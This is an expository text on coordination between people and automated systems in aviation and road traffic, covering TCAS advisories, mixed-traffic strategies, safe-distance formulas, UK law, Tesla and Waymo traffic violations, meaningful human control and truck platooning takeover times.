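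Eurocontrol (2007) describes a similar conflict after the change. A controller had told a Boeing 737 to climb, but TCAS advised it to descend. Both crews followed TCAS, and the planes passed 1,080 feet apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles horizontally.

Pilots also have to know when the rule doesn't apply. Until TCAS issues a resolution advisory, they must obey the controller. Drozdowski reports in *ACAS Bulletin 22* that some crews ignored the controller's instructions after only a traffic warning, or after seeing another plane on the display.

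A crew that disobeys a TCAS advisory can endanger people outside the original conflict. Eurocontrol's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) describes a Boeing 737 that kept descending on a controller's instruction although TCAS had advised a climb. The other plane, following its own advisory to descend, had to descend so far that it came into conflict with a third aircraft. If the 737 had climbed as advised, the first two planes would have passed 600 feet apart after moving only 300 feet each.

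Engineers therefore also changed what TCAS does when somebody breaks the rule. According to Eurocontrol's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), the older version couldn't reverse its advisories if two converging planes stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude, which can happen when one crew ignores its advisory. The newer version checks whether each plane is complying and, if one isn't, reverses the other's advisory, as *TCAS RA Reversal* explains. Engineers had already developed such a modification before the Überlingen accident, and Eurocontrol's analysis for the BFU found that it would have separated the planes if the Boeing's crew had followed the reversal. Guidance from Eurocontrol and IATA, the airlines' association, also covers how to check pilots' compliance from flight data.

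### Three ways to share a street

Aviation has advantages that city streets lack. All pilots are licensed, large aircraft carry compatible devices, and one international body writes the basic rules. Pedestrians have no transponders and often cross away from zebra crossings, judging from a car's movements whether it will stop. These judgements become harder in mixed traffic, where automated vehicles share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, because vehicles of different makes and levels of automation may drive differently.

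*Automated Cars Meet Human Drivers* (Nyholm and Smids, 2020) discusses three strategies: machines could imitate people, people could adapt to machines, or people could stay in charge of the hard cases. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni De Sio, 2023) extends the comparison to pedestrians and cyclists and examines each strategy's drawbacks more closely.

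A car that imitates people would exceed the speed limit where most drivers do. This might be safer in one respect, because a driver stuck behind a car that keeps strictly to the limit may lose patience and overtake dangerously. But elected lawmakers approved the limit, and engineers would in effect be repealing it on those roads. Human drivers sometimes break a rule for a good reason, as when they cross a solid line to avoid a collision. A judge can ask such a driver to explain himself, but a car that has only learned that people cross the line there has copied their behavior without their reason.

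If people adapt to machines instead, everyone follows the written rules more closely. Speed limiters would help, as would alcohol interlocks, which stop a drunk driver from starting the car. The European Union already requires new cars to have a system that warns the driver about the speed limit or holds the car to it, although the driver can override it. Pedestrians are harder to regulate this way. Researchers have tested wearable devices that could alert people on foot to traffic, but a compulsory version would restrict their movement and collect data about where they go. It would also be unfair, since pedestrians never chose to have automated cars on their streets.

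The third strategy gives difficult situations to the driver. He can use his judgement and answer for the result, but he needs time to get back into the task, as with any traded control. A manufacturer could use a contract to make him responsible for constant supervision that few people can manage, and then blame him for a crash. And if he must stay ready throughout, he loses much of the benefit of automation.

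| Strategy | Safety | Democracy | Freedom | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines imitate people | More familiar driving, but also dangerous habits | Engineers decide which laws to relax | People drive and walk as before | Nobody may be able to justify a particular violation |
| People adapt to machines | More predictable traffic, but pedestrians are hard to include | Lawmakers keep their authority | Devices restrict and monitor people | Violations are easier to identify |
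| People decide hard cases | Human judgement, but risky takeovers | Existing laws apply to the driver | The driver must remain available | The driver answers, sometimes for what he couldn't prevent |

### Stepping out in front of a car that always stops

People may also take advantage of a cautious machine. Adam Millard-Ball, a researcher in urban planning, described this problem in 2018 as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a car. We can see how it works with some invented numbers. Suppose that crossing now instead of waiting is worth 1 to a pedestrian, and that being hit would cost her 1,000. If *q* is the probability that the car fails to stop, the expected value of stepping out is

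(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q* = 1 − 1,001*q*

The value of stepping out is positive only if *q* is below about one in a thousand. If human drivers fail to stop one time in 200, stepping out is worth about −4, so the pedestrian waits. If an automated car fails to stop one time in 100,000, stepping out is worth 0.99, so she has no reason to wait and crosses wherever she likes.

Making the car rev its engine or edge forward, as an impatient driver might, won't deter the pedestrian for long if the car always stops, because people will eventually learn that it does. A human driver's threat works because he might really not stop. To restore the deterrent in our example, the car would have to hit about one in a thousand people who stepped out, which no designer could defend.

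People who exploit an automated car's caution may harm its passenger. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo robotaxi and kept it from moving while they asked the woman inside for her phone number. A human driver might have pulled away or at least looked as if he would. Incidents like this show that people can exploit these cars, but not how common it will become. Many pedestrians may still wait for cars to pass out of courtesy, habit or doubt about which ones are automated.

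### Does a fourth strategy avoid the trade-offs?

Mecacci and colleagues propose a fourth strategy, based on the tracking condition of meaningful human control. Instead of adopting one strategy everywhere, the traffic system would change whose reasons it follows according to the situation. They illustrate this with a zebra crossing and four levels of people:

1. pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users;
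2. the drivers and passengers of vehicles;
3. the designers who work for vehicle manufacturers;
4. the road authority, which also represents the law and society's values.

The system follows the lowest level whose reasons are compatible with those of all the higher levels. When a pedestrian crosses lawfully, level 1 has priority and the cars stop. If a driver doesn't want to stop, his automated car stops anyway. If a pedestrian stands on the crossing just to hold up traffic, her reasons conflict with the law, so the car's user gets priority. The user can then sound the horn, take over and steer carefully around her, or leave the car to its default behaviour. He still can't run her over, because level 4 protects her life.

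This improves on applying any one of the three strategies everywhere. Drivers keep their freedom as long as their wishes don't conflict with anyone else's, and nobody has to wear a device. Pedestrians get priority but lose it if they abuse it.

But the original problems return in some situations. The driver who doesn't want to stop loses his freedom to decide, as he would if he had to adapt to the machine. When a pedestrian blocks the car, its user may have to take over, which brings back the risks of leaving hard cases to people. Mecacci and colleagues also suggest allowing some speeding on roads where it is less dangerous. Somebody would have to choose those roads, and if engineers chose them, the democratic problem with imitation would return.

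The strategy therefore shifts most of the trade-offs to two difficult choices, how to rank the levels and how to decide that someone has lost her priority. Mecacci and colleagues don't claim to eliminate every drawback, and they describe placing pedestrians ahead of drivers as a normative decision. It would be better for a legislature to make that decision in public than to leave it to each manufacturer. But a legislature can't judge in each case whether a woman standing at a crossing is blocking the car or waiting for a friend.

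A car's software would have to make that judgement. Varga, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Decision-Making in Shared Spaces*, attempt something similar for a more innocent problem. A pedestrian may hesitate at the kerb although she could cross, while the car waits for her, so that neither moves. Their software would use a camera to estimate from her gestures, posture or eye contact how strongly she intends to cross. It represents this as a number *I* and multiplies the minimum distance between car and pedestrian by it:

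new minimum distance = *I* × normal minimum distance

If *I* is 0.2, the car may pass at a fifth of the normal distance. This ends the deadlock, but it makes a pedestrian's safety margin depend on how accurately a camera system interprets her posture. In the simulations, even pedestrians who intended to cross had values of *I* between 0.5 and 1, so the car could pass some of them at less than the normal distance too. The method also wouldn't stop a prankster from holding up the car by pretending to be eager to cross.

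The rest of the software predicts how the pedestrian will react to the car. It compares when each would reach the point where their paths cross, and predicts that she will walk faster the more time she has to spare. In 100 simulated encounters, the whole controller scored −1.22, compared with −4.52 for one with a more conventional model of pedestrians and −16.50 for one that used fixed rules. The score, where higher is better, combines how close in time the car and pedestrian came to colliding, how long the encounter lasted, and the car's strongest acceleration, with an extra penalty for a collision. Because the scores are for the whole controller in simulation, they don't show how much the deadlock method helped or how real pedestrians would respond to it.

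### From "keep your distance" to a formula

People and machines can follow some norms without knowing what others on the road intend. One is that drivers must keep a safe distance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, gives a formula for that distance. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, also has rules about cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding accidents that others cause.

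Suppose one car is following another and the car in front suddenly brakes. The car behind travels at speed *v*₁ and has a response time *t*, during which it may even accelerate at a rate of up to *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*₁. The car in front travels at speed *v*₂ and brakes at a rate of at most *b*₂. To avoid a collision in the worst case, the gap must be at least

*d* = *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₁ + *at*)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂)

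The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Let both cars travel at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The car behind accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during its response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². The table shows the distances in metres for two response times:

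| | 0.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before the car behind brakes | 10.3 | 32.3 |
| Its braking distance | 55.1 | 66.1 |
| Braking distance of the car in front | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Required gap | 40.4 | 73.4 |

The faster response saves 33 metres. The first result is close to the two-second gap that Britain's Highway Code recommends, which is 40 metres at this speed.

Much of the gap comes from the assumption that the car in front may brake twice as hard as the one behind. Even with no response time, the formula would require a gap of 25 metres. If we assume both cars brake at 8 m/s², the required gap at a half-second response time falls from 40 metres to 13. A truck platoon's much smaller gaps are safe only if the trucks brake about equally hard.

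People have to choose how bad a case to prepare for before the formula can calculate a safe distance. Mobileye's researchers leave that choice to regulators, who may set different values for machines and human drivers. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that such models should include, but doesn't prescribe values for them.

A regulator who assumes slower responses will require longer gaps between cars, which makes each car safer but lengthens the queue. If each car is five metres long, a lane with 40-metre gaps carries about 1,590 cars an hour at this speed, while one with 73-metre gaps carries about 920.

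Other drivers also have to accept the assumptions. If someone pulls into the middle of a 40-metre gap, the automated car is left with about 18 metres and has to drop back. On a busy motorway, this could happen repeatedly, and the traffic behind would have to slow down each time too.

The car in front may also violate the assumptions. If it hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, a car following 40 metres behind, responding in half a second and braking at 4 m/s², will hit it at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). The following car would stop in time if it braked at 8 m/s², but the formula guarantees safety only when its assumptions hold.

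The model also applies to the driver behind the automated car. If he needs 1.5 seconds to respond, he should stay 73 metres back, but few drivers leave that much room. If the automated car brakes hard and he hits it, he is responsible under the model. He may object that he was driving as everyone does and that no human driver would have braked there. Mobileye's researchers can prove that no such collisions would happen if everyone followed the model, but a court or an insurer has to decide whether the driver should have known the model's rules.

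### A careful and competent driver

Lawmakers have mostly judged automated driving against a human driver. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, compares the system with a competent and careful human driver. In one of its annexes, when another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking, and brakes at up to 7.6 m/s². The broader UN regulation of June 2026 also uses a competent and careful driver as its safety standard.

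Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than comparing them with the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The government has planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

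The Act also requires automated vehicles to travel legally, but it defines this as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so a car can occasionally break a rule and still meet the standard. In 2018 the Law Commissions, the public bodies whose work led to the Act, asked whether an automated car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a group of pedestrians. A careful driver might mount the pavement to let an ambulance pass, and an automated car that never did so would hold up the ambulance.

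The Act is clearer about who is responsible for violations. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. A company must take responsibility for the car's behaviour, and regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. This addresses the accountability problem in the first strategy, since someone has to explain a violation even if no human chose to commit it.

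### When machines bend the rules

Manufacturers have already built cars that imitate human violations. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name, once had a setting that let cars roll slowly through some junctions with stop signs if they detected no other traffic, as many human drivers do. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, found that this increased the risk of a crash, and in 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to disable the function.

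In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into the same system in about 2.9 million cars. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including cars that drove through red lights or into the wrong lane, and 14 involved crashes. That month Tesla introduced a more aggressive driving mode called Mad Max. NHTSA asked the company about it and pointed out that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. So a manufacturer can offer a more assertive driving style while the driver remains liable for what the car does. This combines the democratic problem of imitation with the unfair blame of the third strategy.

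Waymo, a robotaxi company, had a reputation for caution, but in 2025 one of its managers told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was making its cars "confidently assertive". This was partly a response to heavy traffic in San Francisco, where a car that always gives way may never get through a junction. In September 2025, police in nearby San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because it had no driver. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the company a notice of noncompliance instead.

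The most serious cases involve school buses. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus that was letting children off, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. At least five of those violations happened after Waymo had updated its software to correct the problem.

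In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles. Some of the cars had slowed or stopped for a bus and then driven on while the bus's signals were still active. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, opened its own inquiry.

These cases differ from Tesla's rolling stops, because nobody at Waymo appears to have decided that its cars should pass school buses. Waymo reported that no one was injured and that, by its own figures, its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do. By that measure, they might well meet the standard of a careful and competent driver. But the rule about school buses protects children by letting them rely on every car to stop. A child who steps out from behind a bus can't check who is driving, and a good average over millions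 of miles doesn't make it reasonable for her to rely on a car that sometimes goes past. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school, and Waymo refused.

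## What must each controller know and be able to do?

Controllers can agree on a norm and still fail because one of them lacks the ability to follow it. Waymo and Austin's school district both wanted Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, but the software couldn't do it reliably.

Controllers can also fail because one of them doesn't understand another. Two Boeing Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, although the pilots and the designers all wanted the planes to stay in the air. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, attribute the crashes to faulty sensors connected to a new automatic control system, to poor design and testing, and to the pilots' ignorance of the system. The pilots knew how to fly an airliner, but according to the paper they didn't know that these planes had the new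 system, so they didn't know how to work with it.

### Operating and cooperating

In their research on human–machine cooperation, Jean-Michel Hoc, Patrick Millot and Marie-Pierre Pacaux-Lemoine distinguish the know-how to operate something from the know-how to cooperate. *Human-machine cooperation*, Pacaux-Lemoine's thesis on how people and machines can share functions, applies both terms to machines as well as people.

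Much of the know-how to cooperate consists of managing interference, which occurs when one controller's actions affect what another is trying to do. Suppose a driver is using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. She speeds up to overtake a lorry, and the car brakes because the lorry is getting close. The driver and the car can each do their own task, but they do both poorly together. If she understood the system, she would change lanes earlier. If the car treated her indicator as a sign that she was about to overtake, it could briefly delay braking.

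*Cooperation between drivers and automation* applies this approach to cars, and contrasts it with earlier models that divided up tasks mainly according to what the machine required. The table shows what each kind of know-how demands of a driver and a partly automated car:

| | Driver | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how | Steer, brake and judge gaps | Detect lanes and other road users, and steer and brake within its domain |
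| Modelling the partner | Know which tasks the car has taken over and where it tends to fail | Estimate whether the driver is watching and what she is about to do |
| Managing interference | Switch the system off before a manoeuvre it would resist | Yield or give a warning when the two steer differently |
| Being predictable | Signal early and answer requests | Act alike in similar situations and show its next move |

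Someone who has driven an older car for years has learned what is in the first row of the table, but hardly any of the rest. The car has a similar imbalance. Its engineers can check lane keeping by measuring the distance to a painted line, but they can't measure as directly whether a driver has understood a warning.

### One person who understands and answers for the system

The tracing condition of meaningful human control requires the person who answers for a system to understand what it can do, which takes practical skill as well as theoretical knowledge. For a driver, Calvert and colleagues divide the condition into four parts: the ability to perform the control tasks, knowledge of the system, knowledge of what is morally right, and awareness of one's own role.

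The person could be someone other than the driver, such as a software designer or an employee in a backup control centre. But a manufacturer can't satisfy the condition just by naming someone in the manual, because that person may be unable to do what the manual requires.

Knowing one's role affects safety as well as blame. A driver who doesn't realise that he is supposed to prevent accidents will probably pay less attention, and we may blame him less if one happens.

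Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, introduced a way to score how far a system meets the condition. An assessor considers four aspects in order, each on a six-point scale from 0 to 5:

1. whether anyone or anything exerts operational control;
2. how far a person is involved;
3. how well that person understands the system and can use it;
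4. how well that person understands his or her moral responsibility for it.

The assessor scores every relevant person on each aspect and keeps the highest score. If that score is higher than the previous aspect's result, the assessor lowers it to match. A low result therefore limits all later results, which is why the method is called a cascade.

The researchers applied the cascade to a car that either a person or software can drive. The first two aspects scored 5 and 4, but the other two scored 2 each, so the final score was 2 out of 5. The car plainly had a controller, but it lacked a person with a good grasp of how the system would behave in practice and of who was accountable for it.

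We can try the same steps on the Level 2 car from the river road, with invented scores for its driver and one of its engineers:

| Aspect | Driver | Engineer | Higher score | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Human involvement | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Understanding of the system | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Moral responsibility | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The car's score of 4 out of 5 is too high. Tracing requires one person who both knows how the car will behave and accepts responsibility for it, but the cascade combined the engineer's knowledge with the driver's acceptance of responsibility. The driver doesn't know that the car will stay in the middle of the lane beside a cyclist. The engineer knows this but doesn't consider himself responsible for how the car passes anyone.

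The problem lies in the order of the calculation. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the score of person *i* on aspect *j*, the cascade gives

min over *j* of (max over *i* of *s*ᵢⱼ) = 4

If we take each person's lowest score first and then keep the best person, we get

max over *i* of (min over *j* of *s*ᵢⱼ) = 2

The driver's lowest score is 2 and the engineer's is 1, so the car gets 2. This order fits the condition better, although the scores are still somebody's judgement.

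### Counting what a driver needs

In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (2019), Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues tried to count what a driver needs at each level of automation. They used a 1983 classification of behaviour by Jens Rasmussen, a researcher on human error. Skill-based behaviour, such as steering, takes no conscious attention. Rule-based behaviour is consciously following a procedure, such as giving way at a junction. Knowledge-based behaviour is working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, such as a first skid on ice.

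They started with a novice who had just passed a European driving test. They took 128 skills, from checking the oil to merging into traffic, from a European working group's list of what such tests should cover. They added 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and 65 kinds of knowledge-based behaviour from advanced driving courses. Then, for each of eight types of driver-assistance system on the market, they subtracted what the system took over and added what it newly required.

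| Level | Skills | Rules | Knowledge-based behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 254 | 65 |
| 1 | 114–127 | 250–255 | 65–81 |
| 2 | 114 | 250 | 81 |
| 3 | 43–114 | 66–250 | 34–81 |

At Level 2, the driver needs 14 fewer skills and 4 fewer rules but 16 more ways of coping with the unfamiliar, so the total barely changes, from 447 to 445. The car takes over tasks she did well without thinking, such as holding a steady distance, but she now has to do things that nobody taught her: supervise the system, understand how it divides the work with her, and know when she can safely do something else.

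The range at Level 3 is wide because one feature may work only in traffic jams and another on most roads. Even the low figures are misleading, because the driver must still take over when the system asks, and she may then need everything on the Level 0 list after months of hardly using it. Skills fade without practice, so a driver who once braked smoothly by habit may have to think about it. Heikoop and colleagues conclude that relying on people as the fallback "appears to be misplaced".

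The counts are rough. Checking the tyre tread has the same weight as merging onto a motorway, and the researchers inferred many of the changes because few studies existed. They describe their figures for Levels 4 and 5 as largely speculative. The direction of the change at Level 2 is more believable than the numbers.

### A driver seven metres behind a truck

When two trucks in a platoon travel at 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, a gap of 0.3 seconds is 6.7 metres. If both trucks brake equally hard until they stop, the safe-distance formula from the previous section reduces to speed multiplied by response time. The following truck therefore has 0.3 seconds to start braking, which is long enough for its computer but not for its driver.

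The driver has slightly longer before the trucks actually touch, because the one in front is still moving. If it brakes at 6 m/s² and the following truck doesn't brake at all, the gap closes after

√(2 × 6.7 / 6) = 1.5 seconds

If it brakes at only 2 m/s², the gap closes after 2.6 seconds.

Calvert and colleagues report that in 2019 Zhang and colleagues tested 22 professional truck drivers in a platooning simulator. Drivers who had been monitoring the system took two to three seconds on average to retake control. Those who had been distracted or resting with their eyes closed took more than five, and then needed more than ten seconds to become fully engaged in driving again. Even an attentive driver is therefore too slow to save the truck if its automatic brakes fail while the lead truck is braking hard.

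The table shows how far the truck travels in the times that researchers have measured:

| What the driver is doing | Time | Distance at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Retaking control after monitoring | 2–3 s | 44–67 m |
| Retaking control after distraction or rest | More than 5 s | More than 111 m |
| Retaking control, average in another group of studies | About 6 s | 133 m |
| Becoming fully engaged after retaking control | 10 s or more | 222 m or more |
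| Understanding other vehicles' relative speeds | Can exceed 20 s | 444 m or more |

The 6-second and 20-second figures measure different things. A driver needs to know how fast the car in the next lane is approaching to change lanes safely, but not to brake. The six-second figure comes from work by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, who found that people take longer when nothing is urgent. It therefore partly reflects how long drivers choose to take, and many would be faster in an emergency. But a fast response isn't necessarily a good one, because drivers can take the wheel before they understand the traffic.

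Average takeover times also obscure how slow some drivers are. In the research that Calvert and colleagues cite, the averages range from 1.5 to 15 seconds. They give the individual times in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment as 2.8 to 23.8 seconds, whereas Calvert, Johnsen and George give 2 to 26. With either range, a designer who allows only enough time for the average driver will give some drivers far too little. If a driver took 26 seconds, the truck would travel almost 580 metres before the driver took over.

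### Which duties are fair?

A duty is fair only if the driver gets the information he needs early enough for nearly everyone in his position to act on it. By this test, a following driver can't fairly be held responsible for backing up the brakes, avoiding an obstacle hidden by the trailer in front, or copying a sudden swerve by the leader. Telling him to stay alert doesn't help much, because even a two-second response is too slow.

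It is reasonable to expect the driver to take back control at a place everyone knows in advance, such as the end of the permitted stretch of motorway. A 30-second warning would give him 667 metres to prepare. He can also inspect his load and tyres before he joins, decide whether to join at all, and leave in good time for his own exit.

Mr Bos expected John's followers to catch a missed exit, a duty that lies somewhere in between. It would be reasonable if the truck announced a change of route and waited for the driver's answer.

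ENSEMBLE, a European platooning project, first planned three levels of platoon. In the middle one, the following driver would not drive but would have to retake control for complicated lane changes or when the platoon broke up. The project later dropped that level. In one of the two that remain, the following driver still steers and watches the road. In the other, if the system can't continue, it must bring the truck to a safe place itself. This divides the work more clearly, although the driver who steers still can't see past the trailer ahead.

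### What the machine must know about itself

A truck must detect that it needs help before it can request it. Calvert and colleagues point out that a system may leave its operational design domain without its own data showing this. They mention a Tesla that hit a crossing truck because unusual light had misled its sensors. The software was working, but its input showed an empty road. A small fault can be worse than a big one in this respect, because it may not trigger the emergency procedure that a big one does.

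A system can also move in and out of its domain. Suppose roadworks have removed 50 metres of lane markings. At 80 km/h, the truck crosses the gap in 2.3 seconds, roughly the time an attentive driver needs to take over. If the system starts handing over control where the markings stop, the driver gets it just as they begin again. An emergency stop would be worse. Calvert and colleagues recommend that the system keep working as well as it can without overreacting, which might mean slowing down and holding its last reliable course while it alerts the driver.

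These short interruptions can easily cause mode confusion, in which a person is wrong about the system's state. When the markings disappear, one driver will grab the wheel and another will wait to see what the truck does. If the truck is waiting for him to take over, nobody is steering. Calvert and colleagues think this could be among the most dangerous situations.

The machine also has to estimate whether the driver is fit to take over. Sensors can detect his hands on the wheel and cameras can follow his eyes, but neither measures what he has understood. The truck drivers in the simulator had their hands back on the wheel within a few seconds but needed another ten or more before they were ready to take over. A truck that withdrew its help as soon as it detected the driver's grip would leave him without support before he was ready. It would be safer to treat the grip as the start of the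 handover and keep supporting his steering for a while.

Researchers at Delft tried heart rate as another signal and found that variation in the time between heartbeats was useful for measuring workload during a takeover request. But the pandemic had reduced their planned experiment to two simulator studies, each with one participant who was a researcher, so this is little more than a check that the equipment and method work.

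### Do displays and training help?

Ship operators can learn of a machine's limits too late. Dynamic positioning automatically holds a vessel in place, and operators described working with it as "99% boredom and 1% panic". When something went wrong, many alarms sounded at once and the operators couldn't get an overview. Calvert and colleagues also report that unmanned aircraft have had about 100 times as many accidents as piloted general aviation for the same amount of flying, and they blame mainly poor controls and displays. Some of that difference may come from the aircraft and the jobs they do, but confusing displays probably contributed.

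Engineers have tried putting a screen on the back of a platoon's leading truck to show following drivers the road ahead. Those drivers then spent more time monitoring and reacted less abruptly in critical situations. Calvert and colleagues leave open whether the drivers also reacted correctly more often, and whether the idea would work with several trucks in a row. A better view doesn't shorten the two or three seconds a driver needs to respond, though it may let the driver start earlier. Earlier platooning trials indicated that extra displays can also distract people from driving.

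A review at Delft sorted 340 papers on displays and other interfaces for automated driving. Most of the research concerned visual information. The research concentrated on Levels 0 and 3, with less on Level 2, where the driver is supposed to supervise the car all the time.

Training might help drivers understand the system better. Calvert and colleagues want truck drivers to learn about their changed role, the short gaps between trucks, and how to join and leave a platoon. Their model is aviation, where pilots have long trained to fly with an autopilot. An accurate understanding matters because drivers may fight the system if they trust it too little, or stop watching if they trust it too much.

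In a focus group, eleven Dutch driving examiners complained that nobody took responsibility for making sure buyers understood their cars' assistance systems. Some doubted that the skills to use these systems could be taught at all and preferred that drivers learn by experience, which leaves open who is responsible for the car while they learn. The group didn't want monitoring to become a key part of driving or of driving lessons, because it demands long training and a temperament that not everybody has. They wanted systems that are intuitive and easy to use instead.

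Eleven examiners can tell us what experienced people worry about, but not how well a course would work. There is even less direct evidence on practice. In the Delft simulator, lane keeping improved over 81 repetitions, but again with a single participant. None of these studies measures how much a course would shorten takeovers or how many crashes it would prevent, so a company that relies on training to make a two-second task possible is guessing.

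When Heikoop and colleagues made their count in 2019, European rules for basic driving courses didn't yet cover driver-assistance systems, so a novice could pass the test and then drive a car without having learned the most important things about how it behaves. A one-time test would also go out of date, because a manufacturer can change the car's behavior with a software update and make the driver's knowledge wrong overnight.

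### Finding the gaps before a crash

To look for such mismatches before anyone is hurt, engineers can list what a design assumes about each controller and compare it with what that controller can do. Carmakers already make one such comparison under ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard, when they assess controllability, or whether the people involved could still avoid harm after a malfunction. But a driver who misunderstands her car may also fail to control it when nothing has malfunctioned.

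Calvert and colleagues describe a hypothetical crash of this sort. Three trucks are approaching roadworks that close their lane. The lead driver is steering his own truck but expects it to change lanes by itself. He becomes worried and swerves into the next lane a few tens of metres before the barrier. The swerve is too sharp for the following trucks to copy automatically, so they signal their drivers to take over with 30 metres to go, which at 20 metres per second leaves 1.5 seconds. Both trucks crash into the roadworks.

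If we go through the case step by step, we find a false assumption at each point:

| Controller | What the design assumes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | He knows which tasks are his | He expects the truck to change lanes |
| Following trucks | The leader's manoeuvres are gentle enough to copy | A late swerve isn't |
| Following drivers | They can take over whenever the truck asks | They have 1.5 seconds and need at least two |
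| Designers | The drivers will handle anything outside the domain | Nobody can |

The drivers in the following trucks had been watching properly, and somebody or something was in operational control throughout. Calvert and colleagues say the failure was in tracing, because no competent person could have controlled those two trucks when it mattered. They add that this was already true before the roadworks came into view. An analyst could therefore have found the problem on paper. The analyst could also use the table to find remedies that don't depend on drivers reacting faster, such as radioing the location of roadworks to the platoon and making it change lanes half a kilometre earlier.

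Safety engineers have started to build models in which the driver and the car share the thinking as well as the steering. In one trial, they applied one such model to scenarios for three existing driver-assistance systems. It showed promise for finding causes of hazards, but analysts still lacked a step-by-step method for using it.

Any such analysis can miss abilities that nobody wrote down as part of the job. Wróbel and colleagues examined 100 shipping accidents and considered what would have happened if the ships had been autonomous. According to Calvert and colleagues, Wróbel's group judged that ships would run aground less often, but that groundings and fires would do more damage because nobody would be on board to deal with them. An empty cab in a truck convoy raises the same concern, because a driver who couldn't have braked in time might still have smelled an overheating brake or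 felt the load shift.

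## Does sharing aims make the whole system more reliable?

A driver can smell an overheating brake when the machine can't detect it. Such differences are useful, so controllers with more in common may not be more reliable. Reliability is the probability that the whole system, including people, does what people require of it under stated conditions for a stated time. To test whether shared aims raise it, researchers could change a machine's aims, keep its sensors and its share of the steering the same, and count the crashes. Two studies of partly automated driving examined similar questions, but neither ran this test.

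### Overtaking beside a motorcycle

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. On each run, the drivers covered 1.4 kilometres of rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, without pedals. They had to keep moving into the opposite lane to overtake nine vehicles travelling at 40 km/h, while five others came towards them. The automation followed a prerecorded path. Once in every automated run, this path led into a motorcyclist without warning, as it might if the car's sensors had missed him.

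Each driver did one run by hand, four with shared control and four with traded control. In traded control, the machine let go when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 newton metres, and gradually took over again once it had stayed below that for more than a second. The table shows how shared control compared with traded control, in standard deviations of each measure:

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
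|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 shorter |
| Driver's strongest torque | 0.57 lower |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 longer |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 higher |
| Steering conflict, steering reversals, jerkiness, distance from the recorded path | No clear difference |

The longer time to collision bears most directly on reliability, and it favours shared control. The reaction times are harder to compare because the researchers detected a response in shared control when the two torques began to conflict, but in traded control when the driver gained authority. They also counted takeovers differently in the two modes. The drivers knew that the system could fail, and they saw it fail in all eight automated runs. On a real road, they might go months without a failure and stop expecting one.

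The machine followed the same kind of path in both modes, so these results are about how to divide control, not whether aims match. The evidence on matching aims comes from the drivers, who scored seven statements from 1 to 10 after each automated run, including "the automated vehicle understood my intentions" and one about working together towards the same goal.

George and colleagues made 15 predictions about how behaviour would relate to these ratings, and the data confirmed one. The more the driver and the car steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood him. This is unlikely to be a fluke, since the p-value of 0.001 is below 0.0033, the threshold under a strict correction for 15 tests. A second relationship was significant but ran opposite to the prediction, as slower drivers felt more in control. None of the driving measures predicted whether drivers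 felt they were working with the car towards the same goal.

The car didn't understand anybody. George and colleagues point out that its settings never changed, so drivers can feel understood by a machine that merely resists them less. A car could therefore seem cooperative and still hit the motorcyclist.

One exploratory result connects the ratings to near misses. In traded control, drivers' feeling that the car had understood them was related to time to collision. But the text calls the relationship positive while the printed slope is negative (−0.253), so we can't tell whether drivers who felt understood had more time to spare or less.

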